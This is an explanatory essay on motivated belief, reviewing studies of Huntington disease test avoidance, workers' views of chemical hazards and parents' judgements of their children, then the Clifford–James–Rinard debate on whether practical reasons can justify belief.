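Huntington disease is an incurable inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age. A person with one affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of having the gene that causes it, and a genetic test can show for certain whether they do. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. Those who had not taken it were too optimistic about their chances, and they made decisions about children, work and savings much as if they did not have the gene, unlike people who knew they had the disease.

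The test takes little time or money compared with what is at stake, so neither is likely to explain why so few people take it. Oster and colleagues argue that the results fit Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Bad news from the test would end a person's hope. By avoiding the test, she can keep hoping for years, though she may plan badly for the future as a result.

Some of this optimism could be reasonable. Suppose half the people with the gene have symptoms by the age of 45, and a woman reaches that age without any. People with the gene are half as likely as people without it to be free of symptoms at 45, so her chance of having it falls from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. If she says 33 per cent, a researcher who expected 50 would wrongly think she was in denial. To show that someone is too hopeful, researchers must compare that person's estimate with the risk for people of the same age and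 state of health.

Engelmann and colleagues also object that the study did not vary people's motives independently of their circumstances. A person might avoid the test because she dreads the answer, or because she was already confident for other reasons and saw little need for it. Both explanations fit the finding that people at higher risk were more likely to take the test, since they would have less hope to lose, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, or more reason to check.

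### Workers who read warning labels

People sometimes accept that a job is dangerous even though they wish to feel safe. For *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, Viscusi and O'Connor surveyed 335 chemical industry workers. They asked them how risky their jobs were, then showed each one a warning label and asked them to imagine that the labeled chemical would replace the ones they worked with.

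Workers who read a label for asbestos, the explosive TNT or an ingredient of tear gas raised their estimates of the risk, wanted higher pay and became more inclined to quit. Workers who read a label for sodium bicarbonate (baking soda) lowered their estimates and did not ask for more money. The workers were evidently responding to the information on the labels, because a general suspicion of chemicals would have made baking soda seem dangerous too.

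This shows that workers can learn from a clear warning, but it is a weak test of whether they deny dangers they live with. The chemicals were imaginary, so a worker could admit that asbestos was deadly without having been exposed to it. If she thought her answer might affect her wages, she also had a reason to call the chemical dangerous. The results also fit Akerlof and Dickens's model, in which denial begins only after a worker has taken the job. A better test would follow workers who accepted the new chemical and ask them again a year later.

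### When fear leads to denial and when it leads to caution

These differences may arise because people deny danger when the evidence is ambiguous. Engelmann and colleagues tested this by making patterns easier or harder to see, and in four experiments they found more wishful thinking about the harder ones. This explanation also fits the field studies, since the warning labels were clear, while nobody knew much about the risk of catching Covid-19 in an office in May 2020. But ambiguity can't explain why Garrett and colleagues' two groups differed, because both saw the same kind of exact figures.

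Another possibility is that people acknowledge a danger when they can do something about it. The participants in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments could not prevent a shock, the workers in the Covid-19 survey had to return, and no treatment stops Huntington disease. The workers who read labels, by contrast, could imagine refusing the job or asking for more money. Being able to act makes accurate beliefs more useful, but it may not be enough to produce them. The workers who refuse masks in Akerlof and Dickens's model are an example.

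None of these studies compared avoidable dangers with unavoidable ones while keeping everything else the same. Engelmann and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some participants can pay to prevent the harm. Suppose a dangerous pattern brings a one-in-three chance of losing £1, an average loss of about 33p. A participant who can pay 10p to cancel the loss should do so if she thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the pattern was dangerous. She needs an accurate belief to protect herself, so if people like her showed less bias than people without this choice, a likely reason would be that they could avoid the harm. However, knowing that she can cancel the loss might also make her less anxious, which could itself reduce her bias. The experimenters would have to measure anxiety to distinguish between these explanations.

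How a threat affects a belief may also depend on whether the belief is about that threat. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, a participant could feel better by deciding that the pattern was safe. In Garrett and colleagues' experiment, a participant dreaded giving a speech, and deciding that burglary was rare would not have relieved that dread. Her fear might have made her more alert to danger without giving her any new reason to deny it. If this is right, a worker who has just heard about a fire at another plant might take an alarming report on her solvent more seriously, while a worker whose only worry is the solvent might look for reasons to doubt the report.

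Neither team tested this, and their tasks differed in other ways. One team asked people to recognise a pattern, and the other asked them to revise an estimate. A researcher could separate the effects of the two kinds of threat by telling half the participants in the dot-counting experiment that they would have to give a speech afterwards. Those expecting to speak should show less wishful thinking about the dots if a background threat makes people more careful, but more if fear of any kind makes people look for comfort.

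## Beliefs that serve a family, a livelihood and a place in the group

Most people who face a danger have others to think about. The worker wants to protect her children from any solvent she might carry home on her clothes, which gives her a reason to notice that it could be harmful. She also wants to keep earning money for them, which gives her a reason to overlook the harm. And she depends on workmates who drive her to the plant and mind the children when she is ill. If they all say the solvent is safe, she has a reason to agree.

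Saying that a belief "serves the family" explains very little, because some family interest would favour it whichever answer a person believed. A useful explanation must identify the specific interest involved. To test that explanation, researchers need to study people for whom that interest favours one answer and their other family interests do not.

Interests can also affect what people do without changing what they believe. Li, Haws and Griskevicius, in *Parenting Motivation and Consumer Decision-Making*, asked 112 students what parents are responsible for. The students rated mothers as more responsible than fathers for a child's immediate needs (7.2 against 6.5 on a nine-point scale) and slightly less responsible for future needs (6.7 against 7.2). In five further experiments, thinking about parenthood made women focus more on the present and men more on the future, and reversing the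 stereotypes reversed the difference. These experiments measured preferences, such as whether people would take a small reward now or a larger one later. A mother thinking about this week's meals may stay at the plant because she gives little weight to an illness twenty years away, even if she believes she will probably get it.

### Whether caring for a child makes people see more danger

Some psychologists think that thinking like a parent makes people warier of anything that could do harm, because looking after young children involves protecting them. Since many social rules protect people, this mindset might also make people condemn rule-breakers more harshly. In *Does Caring Breed Contempt?*, Hofer, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility.

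In the earlier experiment, 34 parents and 19 other people answered "Are you a parent?" either before or after judging various acts. Parents who answered it first were harsher about strange but harmless acts, such as having animal horns attached to one's skull, but no harsher about shoplifting. A later study of 350 parents used the same question and found no effect on a different set of moral judgements.

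Hofer and colleagues ran seven experiments. In one, students looked at photographs of either furniture or kittens and puppies that needed homes. In the other six, participants wrote about looking after a baby or young child, or about something else, such as a class project. Participants in all seven then rated how wrong various acts were, including a chef not washing his hands after using the toilet. Across the experiments, the parental frame of mind made people harsher about potentially harmful acts by 0.06 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.17. The estimate for harmless acts was −0.04. In an eighth study, the researchers approached women in public places. The 143 who had a young child with them judged harmful acts slightly more harshly than the 115 who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

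Almost none of the participants in the first six experiments had children, and writing a paragraph about babysitting may not make a student feel like a mother whose child is coughing. But in the one experiment with many parents, the parents responded no more strongly than the other participants. People who generally feel more tenderness towards children condemned harmful acts more, with a correlation of 0.26, but they may also differ from others in many other ways.

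Even a large effect would have been weak evidence about factual beliefs. A woman can think the chef behaved disgracefully without thinking his customers are likely to fall ill. To find out whether parents see more danger, researchers would have to ask how many customers in a thousand would become ill and compare the answers with the true figure.

Psychologists at the University of California, Davis, found that parents consistently overestimated their children's optimism and played down their worries, according to Medical Xpress' *Parents look on the bright side of kids' worries, study finds* (2012). This may be because the parents wanted their children to be happy, or because the children kept their worries to themselves.

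### Believing that children are worth the money

Parents have usually spent a great deal on their children and can't get it back, which gives them a reason to rationalise the expense. *Idealizing parenthood to rationalize parental investments* (Eibach and Mock, 2011) tested whether reminding parents of it makes them think more highly of parenthood.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Bottom Line of Raising Kids* describes the researchers' first experiment, with 80 parents with at least one child under 18. All read a government estimate that raising a child to that age costs more than $190,000. Half also read that grown-up children often give their ageing parents money and practical help. The parents then said how uneasy they felt and answered questions about parenthood. The questions included whether anything is more rewarding than raising a child and whether adults without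 children feel empty, according to the association's *The Myth of Joyful Parenthood*.

Parents who had read only about the expense idealised parenthood more than the other parents did. When the researchers asked about unease first, these parents also felt more uneasy, and their unease statistically accounted for how much more they idealised parenthood. When the questions about parenthood came first, they were no more uneasy than the others. Praising parenthood may have relieved their unease, as dissonance theory predicts, or the unease may have faded during the few minutes they spent answering. Having another group answer unrelated questions for those minutes would show which explanation is right.

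In a second experiment, parents who had read only about the expense said that they enjoyed time with their children more, and planned to spend more of their free time with them, than parents who had also read about financial help in old age. Those who had read only about the expense were also more enthusiastic than parents who had read about neither, so thinking about the expense apparently made parents more enthusiastic. Without this third group, the result might have meant that reading about financial help led parents to see their children as investments and feel less warmly towards them.

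With 40 parents in each group, the first experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.63 standard deviations or more, so a study with several hundred parents would give a much better estimate. The explanation also relies on dissonance theory, and the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues found little support for that theory. But Sleegers points out that the replication tested only one method and was not meant to refute the whole theory.

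It is also unclear whether these parents believed anything false. A mother who decides that she enjoys her children's company, and then spends her day off with them, may make the belief true. Eibach and Mock assume that raising children mostly makes people feel worse, but *Transition to Parenthood*, by Tran, Ivanova and colleagues, describes research on parenthood and satisfaction with family life as conflicting. The study followed 6,850 Germans for up to 11 years, and 1,196 of them became parents in that time. People who expected more rewards and fewer drawbacks from having children were more likely to have them. So parents would tend to speak more warmly of parenthood than other people even if nobody rationalised. This can't explain the experiments, in which everyone was already a parent, but it is a simpler explanation of why parents in general praise parenthood.

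Eibach and Mock also argue from history. Children once worked on farms or brought home wages, and parents and children were less affectionate with each other. As children became more expensive and stopped earning, people came to believe that raising them was emotionally rewarding. But families also became smaller and fewer children died, and either change could have made parents more affectionate without rationalisation.

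### How well parents know their own children's abilities

Dizon-Ross (2019), in *Parents' Beliefs about Their Children's Academic Ability*, compared parents' beliefs with test scores in 2,634 households in Malawi, each with at least two children in primary school. Parents guessed how two of their children had scored, out of 100, on the previous term's tests. Their guesses averaged 62.4, while the actual scores averaged 46.8. They guessed too high for 79 per cent of the children, and 31 per cent of parents were wrong about which of the two had done better.

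A child's scores on different tests in the same term correlated at about 0.8, while parents' guesses correlated with their children's scores at only about 0.3. Poor tests are therefore not the main reason for the parents' errors.

A wish to think well of one's children could explain why parents guessed too high, but it doesn't readily explain why so many were wrong about which of their children was doing better. Dizon-Ross blames obstacles to information. Schools sent report cards home, but 60 per cent of parents did not know what was in the last one. Of those parents, half had never received it, and half of the others could not read. Children carried the cards home, and parents whose children had done badly were less likely to receive them.

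Missing report cards can make parents too hopeful even if they don't want to be. Suppose a boy does well in half his terms, and hands over nine in ten of his good reports but only half of his bad ones. His mother sees a good report 45 per cent of the time, a bad one 25 per cent and nothing 30 per cent. Of the reports she sees, 64 per cent are good, so she will overrate him if she ignores the missing ones. A missing report should worry her, because it is five times as likely after a bad term as after a good one. She may not think of this because she is tired, or because she trusts her son.

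Dizon-Ross then had surveyors explain the scores to a randomly chosen half of the households. When asked how their child would do on a test that day, these parents predicted scores that differed from the previous term's by an average of 12.7 points, compared with 21.3 for the other parents. We would expect some difference even among informed parents, because a child may have improved since the last tests. The informed parents also chose workbooks that suited their children's level much better. Most of them apparently accepted the scores, though they could have dismissed them to protect a flattering belief.

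More accurate beliefs did not help every child. Parents who were told how their children were doing in school became more likely to keep stronger pupils enrolled and less likely to keep weaker ones enrolled. A mother's false belief that her son is doing well may therefore keep him in school, but it could also divert money from a sister who would learn more.

Nicoletti, Sevilla and Tonei (2022), in *Gender Stereotypes in the Family*, studied 2,916 Australian children aged eight or nine. Depending on the subject, between 60 and 70 per cent of parents thought their child was doing better than classmates, while only 7 to 13 per cent thought their child was doing worse. Parents also overrated boys more than girls in mathematics. The researchers compared parents interviewed before and after they received the results of a national test. Those interviewed afterwards no longer favoured boys, but they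 still overrated their children. Teachers did not systematically overrate the same pupils.

Nicoletti and colleagues suggest that parents enjoy thinking well of their children, which would make the overrating motivated. But the test reports compared each child with the national average, while the interviewers asked about classmates. In a strong school, a child can be above the national average and below most of the class. Parents, unlike teachers, don't see the whole class. Giving parents their child's rank within the class would better test whether they resist unwelcome news.

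A belief can be biased towards the pleasant answer and still reflect real differences, just as a scale that adds two kilograms to everyone's weight still shows who is heavier. In a study of 1,073 primary school pupils, *The effects of special educational needs and socioeconomic status* reports that parents rated the children's abilities higher than teachers did. But the parents' ratings were as closely related to the pupils' scores on an ability test as the teachers' were.

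Some parents underrate their children. Ideas for India's *How socioeconomic status shapes parental beliefs about child academic achievement* reports that poorer parents in India, the United States, Kenya and Ghana were more likely to think their child was below average. The gap between rich and poor parents' beliefs was often larger than the gap between their children's results. Love for a child therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make parents overrate her, because poor parents should then do so as much as rich ones.

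Distrust can also look like wishful thinking. The broadcaster KQED describes an American experiment in which parents discounted a poor test score when their child's grades were good. Kalil, a researcher quoted in the article, compares this to sticking one's head in the sand. However, 40 per cent of the parents said tests were biased, and fewer than 20 per cent thought tests captured their children's skills. A parent who thinks tests measure very little should give them little weight whether the score is good or poor. The researchers could find out whether wishful thinking also played a part by checking whether the same parents discount a good test score when the grades are poor.

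Schneider (2024), in *Parental Motivated Reasoning*, registered a more direct test with Norwegian parents of seventh-graders. Schneider planned to give parents signals about how their child compared with others, and to vary how much those signals reflected on the parents themselves. If parents respond less to bad news only when it reflects on them, distrust of tests can't fully explain their response.

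Overrating a child may help the child at school. The Conversation's *You're the best* describes a study of 2,602 Australian children in which those with more optimistic mothers later did better at school and were more interested in it, regardless of the family's social position. Nicoletti and colleagues estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in overrating at age eight or nine raised scores two years later by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They compared reading and mathematics within each child, which rules out explanations such as general intelligence or a richer home. But some of the apparent overrating may have been accurate knowledge that the test didn't capture, for example if a mother had noticed that her daughter had just begun to understand fractions.

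### Believing what keeps a wage coming in

Parents seldom lose money by thinking well of a child, but a worker who accepts that her industry does harm may feel she has to leave it. Suppose a survey finds that coal miners are more likely than their neighbours to doubt that burning coal warms the climate. The miners' need for a wage may have changed their beliefs, or they may have picked them up from workmates they trust. They may also believe that coal warms the climate but not want to say so to an interviewer.

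Or they may have doubted it before they became miners. Suppose 30 per cent of people in a district doubt the climate science, and 20 per cent of doubters become miners, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Then 46 per cent of miners will be doubters, compared with 28 per cent of other workers, though nobody has changed their mind. A researcher could check for this by asking people before they choose a job and again a few years later, or by following miners whose pit closed for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If they doubted the science because they needed the wage, some of them should become more willing to accept it after losing that wage, although they would still have the same friends and perhaps the same pride in the work. The optimism of workers called back during Covid-19 is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations, because they had not chosen their return dates.

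*The interaction among life and work stress, and cognitive biases* (Shultz, Keren and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2013 study by Probst and colleagues of unreported workplace accidents. Workers with secure jobs reported about as many accidents as they had, while workers who feared for their jobs commonly reported fewer than they had. A worker who hides a burn from her manager still knows that she was burned, so under-reporting is not evidence that job insecurity changed workers' beliefs about the danger.

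Silence can, however, give other people false beliefs. Suppose 20 workers are hurt in a year and only 8 report it. A new employee who reads the accident log may conclude that the plant is fairly safe. She has no wish to believe this yet and has reasoned sensibly, but the log is missing 12 injuries because her colleagues needed their jobs and kept quiet.

Shultz and colleagues studied 206 utility workers in Iowa. They described three hazards at work and offered responses ranging from "I will not spend time thinking about this issue" to doing something about it. In one scenario, each extra point on a 12-to-60 scale of work stress lowered the odds of choosing to act by about 10 per cent. In the other two, work stress made no clear difference. The stress scale covered job insecurity along with physical effort, support from colleagues and much else, so the workers who chose not to act may have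 been overworked rather than afraid of losing their jobs. The scenarios also measured what workers said they would do, not how dangerous they thought the hazards were.

People often neglect safety even when they know the risk. Shultz and colleagues describe melioration, the tendency to weigh a small, certain inconvenience now more heavily than a much larger harm later. Someone may leave her ear protectors off because they are uncomfortable, even though she expects the noise to damage her hearing. Researchers who infer her beliefs from her behaviour will wrongly conclude that she denies the danger.

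Experiments with money avoid some of these problems, but their results are mixed. Qiao's participants moved their estimates slightly towards the answer that paid more, while Barron's did not favour good news on average. *Belief updating*, the paper on Barron's experiment, reports no sizeable subgroup that did. Small sums in a laboratory may have less effect than a wage that feeds a family, or wanting money may change beliefs only a little.

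### Believing what the group believes

The worker's neighbours can reward or punish her for what she thinks as well as what she does. The philosopher Williams argues in *Socially adaptive belief* that people's beliefs respond to such rewards and punishments. On this account, people unconsciously expect others to treat them better for holding certain beliefs, and come to hold those beliefs even when the evidence is poor.

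Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of socially adaptive belief. Some are beliefs a person would benefit from spreading. If the worker's neighbours think she is an unusually careful mother, they may trust her with their own children, and she will find it easier to persuade them if she thinks so too. Others show loyalty. If she agrees that outsiders exaggerate the dangers of the plant, her workmates can see that she is on their side.

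Joshi argues in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* that such beliefs are likely when being wrong does the believer almost no harm, other people care what she believes, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. The worker's beliefs meet these three conditions to different degrees.

| Question | Harm to her if she is wrong | Whether others care what she thinks | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
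| Will the solvent on her bench make her ill? | Large | Yes | Hard |
| Would stricter national rules on solvents destroy jobs? | Almost none | Yes | Hard |
| Is the canteen open on Sunday? | Small | No | Easy |

The theory applies best to the question about national rules. If a bad law would cost the worker $50,000, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether it passes, a mistaken opinion costs her half a cent on average. Disagreeing with her workmates might cost her $1,000 if it meant losing the lift to work and the help with the children. Joshi points out that this holds even when the subject is very important. A wrong climate policy could do enormous harm, but one voter's mistake has almost no effect on the policy, and the rest of the world shares whatever effect it has.

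The economist Anthony Downs used similar reasoning in 1957 to explain why voters know so little about policy. Reading bills takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election. Joshi notes that this reasoning explains ignorance but not bias. Saving time gives a voter no reason to read selectively, or to look for mistakes only in arguments she dislikes, but social rewards could give her one.

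Joshi accepts that rewards can't make people believe just anything, but they can influence beliefs more when the question is complicated. The worker can read the economist her workmates recommend, find him convincing, and never read the one they laugh at. She will think she believes him because of his arguments.

### Whether it is enough to say the right thing

The worker's friends can't see what she thinks, so it might be enough for her to agree with them aloud. She could then keep both her friends and an accurate belief. If lying about one's opinions is easy, social rewards should change what people say without changing what they believe.

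Joshi replies that people are good at telling whether someone believes what she says, and that beliefs show in unguarded remarks and actions. Pretending also takes effort, because she has to remember who is listening, and saying one thing while thinking another can be uncomfortable. She avoids these problems if she believes what the group believes.

This argument is more convincing for someone who lives and works with the same people for years, because she has many more chances to give herself away than someone who attends one meeting a month. Joshi's point about detecting lies resembles Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, and McKay and Dennett could find no direct evidence for that theory. The point about discomfort relies on dissonance theory, so the failed replication weakens it too.

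Researchers could test the objection by asking for opinions in private and paying people for accurate answers. If members of a group then gave the same answers as outsiders, the group had influenced only what they said. If they still gave the group's answer, they probably believed it. That would not show that rewards for holding the belief had caused it, since they might have learned it from one another.

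Levy's account of misplaced trust is hard to separate from Williams's because the people whose goodwill the worker needs are also the people who tell her about the solvent. Levy thinks it sensible to give more weight to people who share one's values. But Joshi cites a 2019 study by Marks and colleagues in which participants wrongly judged people who shared their politics to be more reliable at recognising shapes, even though the participants earned money for accuracy. Shared politics is no evidence of skill at sorting shapes, so the participants had no good reason to trust these people more on that subject. They might have done so from loyalty or from a general habit of trusting people like themselves.

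To separate the two accounts, an experimenter could give everyone the same information from a stranger, then tell some participants that their group will see their answers. The group would offer only approval or disapproval, without adding any evidence. If Williams is right, those participants' private beliefs should still move towards the group's view when the evidence is hard to judge and a mistake does them little harm.

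The Cardiff article also argues that the traditional explanation, in which people deceive themselves to protect their self-image or feel better, is largely mistaken. Experiments by Engelmann and colleagues count against that argument. Participants were worse at recognising a pattern that might bring an electric shock, even though calling it safe would not have won them anyone's approval. Comfort seems able to influence a belief without social rewards. In ordinary life, comfort and social rewards often favour the same belief, as when the worker and her friends would all like the solvent to be harmless.

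Whether such beliefs come mainly from fear or from social rewards affects how they might be changed. Other people can do little to make an illness less frightening, but they can change how they treat someone who admits she is worried. If social rewards are the main cause, a foreman who thanks workers for raising doubts might change more beliefs than one who hands out more leaflets.

### Political loyalty and skill with numbers

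Joshi cites a study by Kahan and colleagues (2017) in which even people with strong numerical skills made mistakes when the data went against their politics.

| | Accidents fell | Accidents rose |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with strict rules | 200 | 100 |
| Plants without strict rules | 90 | 30 |

Accidents fell in 67 per cent of the plants with strict rules and 75 per cent of the plants without them. At a glance, though, strict rules seem to work, because accidents fell in 200 of the plants that had them. Someone who opposes the rules will dislike that impression, look again and work out the percentages. Someone who supports them may be just as capable of doing so, but sees no need. If the raw numbers made the rules look ineffective, the supporter would work out the percentages and the opponent would not.

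Both people can do the arithmetic, but whether they do it depends on what they want to find. The parent who stops reading once a report reassures her is doing the same thing. Prior beliefs offer another explanation. A person with good reason to think that strict rules work might sensibly suspect that she had misread a table showing the opposite.

Motivated numeracy is the claim that skill with numbers makes political bias worse, because skilled people are better at finding the answer they want. Showing that skilled people make biased mistakes isn't enough to establish this, since less skilled people might make as many or more. Joshi also cites work suggesting that political knowledge usually increases bias, but Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found little evidence that analytic thinking does. Their finding doesn't refute Kahan's result, because they measured a different skill and used a different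 task, but it is a reason to doubt that being good at reasoning generally makes people more partisan.

### How to test whether the need to provide changes belief

None of these studies varied how badly a family needed a wage and then measured what the earner believed about the dangers of the job. An experiment could do this by recruiting workers who handle a chemical of uncertain safety and giving a random half of them a grant large enough for their families to manage without the wage for a year. The grant would change how much they needed the job but not the evidence about its dangers. Before an inspector measured the fumes, each worker would privately predict the result and earn money for accuracy. Her employer would never see the prediction.

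The grant gives workers no information about the chemical, so it should not directly change what an unbiased person believes. Workers receive it at random, so the two groups should not differ in why they took the job, and they make their predictions privately, so they have little reason to hide what they think. If workers with the grant predict more fumes than those without it, needing the wage probably lowers workers' estimates.

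Another likely explanation is that the grant relieved a lack of time instead of weakening a wish, since a worker with more money might cut her overtime and spend the evenings reading about the chemical. Thaler's method can help tell these explanations apart. Each worker would give her median estimate of the fumes, hear from a source that the true level is "above" or "below" it, and judge how likely the source is to be truthful. Because the estimate is her median, the message is no evidence about the source's honesty, however much she has read.

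In Thaler's model, people who want something to be true act as if they had received an extra signal that it is. Suppose workers without the grant think, on average, that a source is 55 per cent likely to be truthful if it says "below" and 45 per cent likely if it says "above". Their wish would then have about the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or about 1.2. Among workers with the grant, both figures should be closer to 50 per cent.

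This would show whether needing money affects belief, but not whether having dependants does. Comparing workers with and without children would be a poor test, because parents also differ from other workers in age, savings and much else. A laboratory experiment could instead randomly vary who benefits. If the true answer to a factual question turned out to be low, a prize would go to the participant, her child or a stranger's child. Parents may treat a child's money as their own, so the prize should be something the family would not otherwise buy, such as a course of music lessons. Each parent could face all three versions in random order, as Qiao's participants did with equal and unequal payoffs, so that researchers could compare her answers.

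The same method could separate the motive to earn for a child from the motive to protect one. The researchers would ask the worker about the fumes at the plant and the paint in her children's bedroom, promising to replace the paint for free if it proved harmful. Finding danger in the fumes would threaten her wage, while finding it in the paint would protect her children. If caring for children makes people more alert to danger, she should be readier to trust a source that says "above" about the paint than about the fumes.

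A study like this would need roughly 1,100 workers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference, if answers typically varied by about 25 points from one person to another.

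## Whether it can be rational to believe what helps one live

Even if an experiment showed that workers see less danger in a chemical when their families need the wage, the workers might still have good reason to believe what they do.

1. A person ought to do whatever best protects her life and her children.
2. Sometimes, holding a certain belief does that.
3. So she sometimes ought to hold that belief, even against the evidence.

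An epistemic reason for a belief concerns whether it is true, and a practical reason concerns whether holding it does good. An alarming report gives the worker an epistemic reason to think the solvent is dangerous, while her peace of mind gives her a practical reason to think it is safe. The argument holds only if practical reasons can settle what she ought to believe, as they can settle what she ought to do. It also requires that she can control what she believes, and that nothing else she could do would protect her family equally well.

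### A patient, a worker and a parent

In *Equal Treatment for Belief*, Rinard describes a patient who is much more likely to recover if she believes, against the evidence, that she will. This is a thought experiment, and the evidence that hope prolongs life is weak. If the belief would raise her chance of recovery from 30 to 40 per cent, she would have a strong practical reason to hold it, though she would probably still die. If it would raise her chance to 80 per cent, the evidence would support the belief as soon as she held it. In either case, she would do well to name a guardian for her children before she forms the belief, because someone certain of recovery may not bother.

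The worker's case is weaker, because going to work feeds her family whatever she believes about the solvent. She can believe it is probably dangerous, wear gloves, and still do the job. Believing it is safe helps feed her family only if she would otherwise be too frightened to go to work.

In the third case, the police accuse a woman's son of robbery, and she believes he is innocent. Her belief may keep him from despair. She may also have good evidence for it, since she has known him all his life. Suppose she starts with odds of 20 to 1 that he is innocent, and the police evidence is ten times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Her odds fall to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. A stranger who started at even odds would end at 9 per cent. The mother needs a practical reason to believe in his innocence only if the evidence is much stronger. If it were a hundred times as likely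 given his guilt, her odds would fall to 1 to 5, or 17 per cent.

### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), tells of a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that he doubts is safe. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and sincerely comes to believe it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford considers him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford concludes that believing anything on insufficient evidence is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone".

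The story doesn't establish such a general rule. The shipowner risked other people's lives to save money, so someone who judged beliefs only by their consequences would condemn him too. One might also say his mistake was not having the ship inspected, which he could have done however sure he felt. Clifford agrees that the shipowner owed the passengers an inspection, but argues that a person who already holds a belief, or wants to, can't investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. The experiments in which people looked harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence support this claim.

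Clifford extends the rule to seemingly harmless beliefs by arguing that they do harm indirectly. He says that parents pass their beliefs on to their children, that believing things for comfort weakens the habit of testing them, and that someone who doesn't care whether a thing is true encourages her neighbours to lie to her. He gives no evidence for these causal claims. A woman who allows herself one hopeful belief about her health may stay careful about everything else.

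The rule seems hard on people with little time. Clifford imagines a busy man who says he has no time to study a question, and replies that the man should then have no time to believe. But Clifford also thinks people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak for belief. The worker could therefore go to work without believing the solvent is safe.

### James's reply and its conditions

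The philosopher and psychologist William James answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He pointed out that people want to believe truths as well as avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. Someone who never believes anything makes no mistakes but misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells soldiers to stay out of battle rather than risk a wound.

James did not think people may believe whatever they like. Their wishes may decide a question only under four conditions:

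- Both answers seem possible to the person (the choice is "live").
- She can't avoid choosing, because waiting has the same effect as choosing one of the answers (it is "forced").
- The stakes are high, or the opportunity won't come again (it is "momentous").
- The evidence can't settle the question.

James also defends beliefs that help make themselves true. A man who trusts that others like him may become more likeable. A few robbers can hold up a whole train because each passenger expects to be alone if he resists, and the passengers would win if each believed the others would join in.

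The worker's belief fails the fourth condition, because a laboratory could measure the fumes. James says that facts about nature don't depend on us and that we can usually wait for evidence about them. The patient has a better claim if her confidence can make her recovery likely. The accused man's mother might also have a better claim if the evidence was evenly balanced at the end of the trial, although her faith can't change whether he committed the robbery.

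### Evidentialists and pragmatists

Evidentialists hold that only epistemic reasons count for or against a belief, while pragmatists hold that practical reasons count too. Rinard defends a pragmatist view called Equal Treatment, on which the same general principles govern what people should do and what they should believe. In *No Exception for Belief*, Rinard (2017) argues that if wearing a raincoat is rational just when it has the highest expected value, then believing something is rational under the same condition. Evidence usually still matters on this view, because true beliefs tend to help people get what they want.

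An evidentialist could tell the patient to act as if she will recover without believing it. Rinard replies that in some possible cases only real belief would help. The evidentialist could then say that the patient should make herself believe it, perhaps by taking a pill, even though she shouldn't hold the resulting belief. Rinard counts Kelly, who discusses such self-induced beliefs in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, among the defenders of this answer. Rinard objects that this answer leaves the patient unable to do everything she should, since she can't take the pill and also lack the belief.

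Some evidentialists avoid this problem by saying that she should only try to believe. Rinard objects with a case of two mines, each with hundreds of trapped miners. A billionaire will rescue the people in a mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even. Both captains try to believe it. Captain Merriweather succeeds and saves his team, but Captain Bellwether fails and his team dies. If the captains should try to believe it but should not believe it, then Bellwether did everything he should have done and Merriweather did not, which Rinard finds absurd.

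The evidentialist can answer that Merriweather did something admirable and also ended up with an unsupported belief. People make similar distinctions about other attitudes. A prize for being afraid of a kitten would be a good reason to make oneself afraid, but it wouldn't make the kitten dangerous. Much of the dispute is then about whether "What should I believe?" is a question about what the evidence supports or about what would be best, all things considered.

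Rinard thinks neither side has an argument that ought to persuade the other. *Against the New Evidentialists* (Rinard 2015) criticises recent attempts to give such an argument for evidentialism. These attempts set such strict conditions on what counts as a reason that practical reasons for action would not meet them either, yet nearly everyone accepts that there are practical reasons for action.

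Another objection to pragmatism is that people can't believe something just because it would be useful. Rinard answers with the example of a person whose family will break up unless she believes in God. She goes to services and spends time with religious people, knowing that what she hears will persuade her. What she hears causes her belief, but her reason for believing is to keep her family together. Similarly, pressing the brake causes a car to slow down, but the driver's reason for slowing down may be to avoid a speeding ticket.

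The worker could do something similar by eating lunch only with colleagues who call the solvent safe. But if she remembers why she chose them, she should give their agreement almost no weight, because she would have heard the same thing if the solvent were dangerous. Rinard replies that people often keep beliefs that they know have irrelevant causes. A philosopher may know that she would hold different views if another university had offered her more money, and still keep her views. This shows that people can keep such beliefs, but not that they have good grounds for them.

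Shipley's idea that practical stakes affect how much evidence is enough is a version of pragmatic encroachment. Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, distinguishes this from the view that practical concerns are themselves reasons to believe. Pragmatic encroachment tends to make comforting beliefs harder to justify. If wrongly calling the solvent safe would be nine times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, the worker should be at least 90 per cent sure before she treats it as safe. The shipowner should have been even more certain, because so many lives were at risk.

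### Whether truth matters for its own sake

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that there is a special "ought" for beliefs. He thinks true beliefs can have moral, personal or aesthetic value. Doctors, for example, have a moral duty to find out what cures their patients, and a football fan has a personal interest in knowing when his team plays. Where a true belief has no such value, Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false one. He compares calling a belief unjustified to calling a chess move weak, which assumes the player has a reason to win. If she doesn't care about winning, and her opponent would be badly upset to lose, she needn't play the best move.

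Papineau gives the example of John, who has an untreatable cancer that is common in his family. John feels well, assumes he is healthy and doesn't get tested. Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong if knowing would make no practical difference to anyone.

Few real cases meet that condition. If the cancer runs in John's family, his children may want to know about it, and he may want to save more for them. Not knowing can lead to poor plans, as it can with Huntington disease.

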